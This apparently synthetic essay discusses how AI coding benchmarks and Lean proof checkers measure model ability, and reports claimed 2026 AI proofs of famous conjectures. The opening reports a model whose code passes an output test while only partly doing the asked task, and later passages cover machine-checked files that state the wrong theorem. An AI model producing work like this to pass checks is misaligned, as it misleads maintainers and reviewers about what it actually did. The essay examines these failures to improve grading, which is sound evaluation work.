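In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, it used the new function only for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The user would see the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. Under the maintainer's criteria, this was a reason to reject the model's change.

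The people who wrote each task also tried to defeat their own grading. They posed as lazy or dishonest programmers and looked for a wrong solution that would pass, then wrote a correct but unusual solution to see whether it would fail. This is a sensible way to look for both kinds of error before testing any model. Lu and colleagues report that wrong solutions pass 81% less often than on SWE-Bench Pro.

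Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, added larger tasks and stricter criteria. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and a similar part has the same bug, a good programmer should fix both without being told. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at the time, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version of the benchmark. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

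A change scores zero if it fails any essential criterion, and loses points for lesser faults if it passes them all, so the model's score of 49.1% is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. The share that met every essential criterion must have been at least 49.1%, and was probably higher. To compare the model with people, we would also need to know how human programmers score on the same criteria, since METR's maintainers turned down almost a third of the human changes they reviewed.

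FrontierCode measures what employers and maintainers want more closely than unit tests do, but less objectively. A language model that judges readability may be biased toward certain styles, and a coding model could learn to write in those styles.

### What a proof checker checks

A unit test covers one input, while a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, the user writes a theorem, the definitions it needs and a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the earlier ones and a short list of axioms, and rejects any step that doesn't, however plausible it sounds.

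A Lean proof that a function finds the median of every list would make it unnecessary to test the function on particular lists. No such proof exists for the function above, because it gets some lists wrong. But suppose the programmer describes the median as the number with as many others before it as after it, meaning in order of size, and the formal version refers to positions in the list instead. The faulty function satisfies that version for every list with an odd number of items, and Lean would accept a proof of this. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't prove what the programmer meant.

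Such mismatches do occur. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers, some with proofs in Lean. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem their paper was about.

Other ways to get an empty proof past Lean are easy to notice. A user can write "sorry" in place of a step, which leaves a gap, or add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, but Lean can list every axiom and gap that a proof depends on. A person who understands the mathematics has to decide whether the formal statement matches the intended one, but they need to read only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

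### Spheres that are not smoothly the same

In papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns when two spaces count as the same. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere because two numbers, such as latitude and longitude, specify a position on it. The four-dimensional sphere is the corresponding surface in five-dimensional space.

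Two spaces are topologically the same if we can match their points one to one by a map that is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly the same if some such map is also smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of map with y = x³. This function is smooth and its inverse, the cube root, is continuous, but the graph of the cube root is vertical at zero, so the inverse isn't smooth there.

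The conjecture held that any smooth space topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same as it. To disprove it, the model had to find such a space with no suitable smooth map to the sphere. Ruling out one map was not enough, because another might work. The model therefore used an invariant, a quantity that must agree whenever two spaces are smoothly the same. If the quantity differs, no suitable map exists.

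The theorem Lean checked is that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) compared the formal statement of the conjecture with the usual one. The formal statement is adapted from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and covers smooth four-dimensional spaces in general, with no extra assumption that would make the result easier to prove.

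Go Check Yourself still has to go through the many definitions that appear only inside the proof. These matter less than the ones in the final statement, because if the model had defined one of its invariants wrongly, the steps that relied on it would no longer lead to a theorem about spheres stated in standard terms, and Lean would reject the proof.

One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the six papers also conclude, for instance, that there are infinitely many such spheres. The Lean proof doesn't cover this, so mathematicians have to read the papers to check it. In *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, 杨 (2026) reports OpenAI's own warning that results without a formal proof may contain problems.

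The lead paper also reaches the main result by a different method from the one Lean checked, using a theory that the mathematician Kim Morrison developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted but noted that this second argument had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Morrison has started writing one and invited others to set their AIs to work on it.

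### An operator with no invariant subspace

Two days earlier, Anthropic had released a solution to the invariant subspace problem that an internal version of Claude had produced. An invariant subspace is a smaller part of a space that a movement maps into itself. The axis of a spinning globe is an example, because every point on the axis stays on it. The problem concerns movements called bounded linear operators on a Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles.

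Mathematicians wanted to know whether every such operator on a complex, separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without one.

With a slightly different formal statement, the proof could have shown only what mathematicians already knew. Banach spaces have lengths but not necessarily angles, and mathematicians had already found operators on some of them that have no invariant subspace. Lean would also have accepted a proof about one of those operators. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) traced the definitions in the statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. The auditors also rebuilt the proof and ran it through three checkers written in different programming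 languages, so a bug in one of them is very unlikely to explain the pass.

### What the proofs reveal about the models

A model could not have remembered these answers, because nobody had found them before. Some problems listed as open have already been solved. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Novaknown reports that 14 of those solutions were already in earlier papers. But the sphere and subspace problems were far more famous, and specialists would have known if anyone had solved them.

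The models did use earlier ideas, such as the theory that Morrison helped to develop, but so do human mathematicians. Luck isn't a plausible explanation either, because a model can't guess a long argument in which every step has to be valid, even if it may guess a numerical answer. The false pass rate is therefore about as low as a test can make it, and the proofs are overwhelming evidence that these systems can do original mathematics at a very high level.

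They are much weaker evidence of how reliably the systems can do it. Companies announce the problems that their models solve, and we would also need to know how many they attempted. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of proving a certain theorem each time it tries. In 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The checker picks out the correct proof, so the company can publish it and throw the failures away. Someone who asked the same model once would almost certainly get a wrong proof and, without a checker, might not notice. The low success rate doesn't make the published theorem less true, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the model for work that no program can check.

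Anthropic did describe one failure. In August 2026 a member of staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but proved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros are where the hypothesis places them, and Claude raised this figure to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. Claude had proved the hypothesis by the end of November, so its failure in August was a poor guide to what it would achieve within a few months.

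The November proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers accept it, but Novaknown reports that nobody can explain why it works. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians also value a proof for the ideas they can use elsewhere, and passing a checker doesn't show whether a proof contains any that a person could follow. If the target skill includes explaining mathematics, a better test would be to have the model teach the argument to specialists and see whether they can apply it to a new problem.

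### Papers that their authors may not understand

Mathematicians and computer scientists now have to make the same distinction when they judge one another's work. A correct paper on an important problem used to be good evidence that its author understood the problem, because few people could write one without understanding it. Suppose that 90% of researchers who understand a subject could produce such a paper, compared with 5% of those who don't. If the odds that an author understands the subject start out even, a paper raises them to 18 to 1. If AI increases the 5% to 50%, an equally good paper raises them to only 1.8 to 1.

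STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for this reason. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each paper now needs a video of an author explaining the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

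The video, in which an author explains the proof, is a follow-up test, since someone who merely passed on a model's proof should find it harder to explain than someone who worked it out. But an author can rehearse a video or have a model write the script, whereas unexpected questions are harder to prepare for.

Hiring committees are in a better position to ask them. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a proposal from a group of theory faculty that committees test how well candidates understand their own papers. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones. A committee with only three recent papers has time to ask what would go wrong if an assumption were dropped, or why a simpler method fails. It would still have to decide how much to value candidates who are good at getting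 new results from AI but can't answer such questions.
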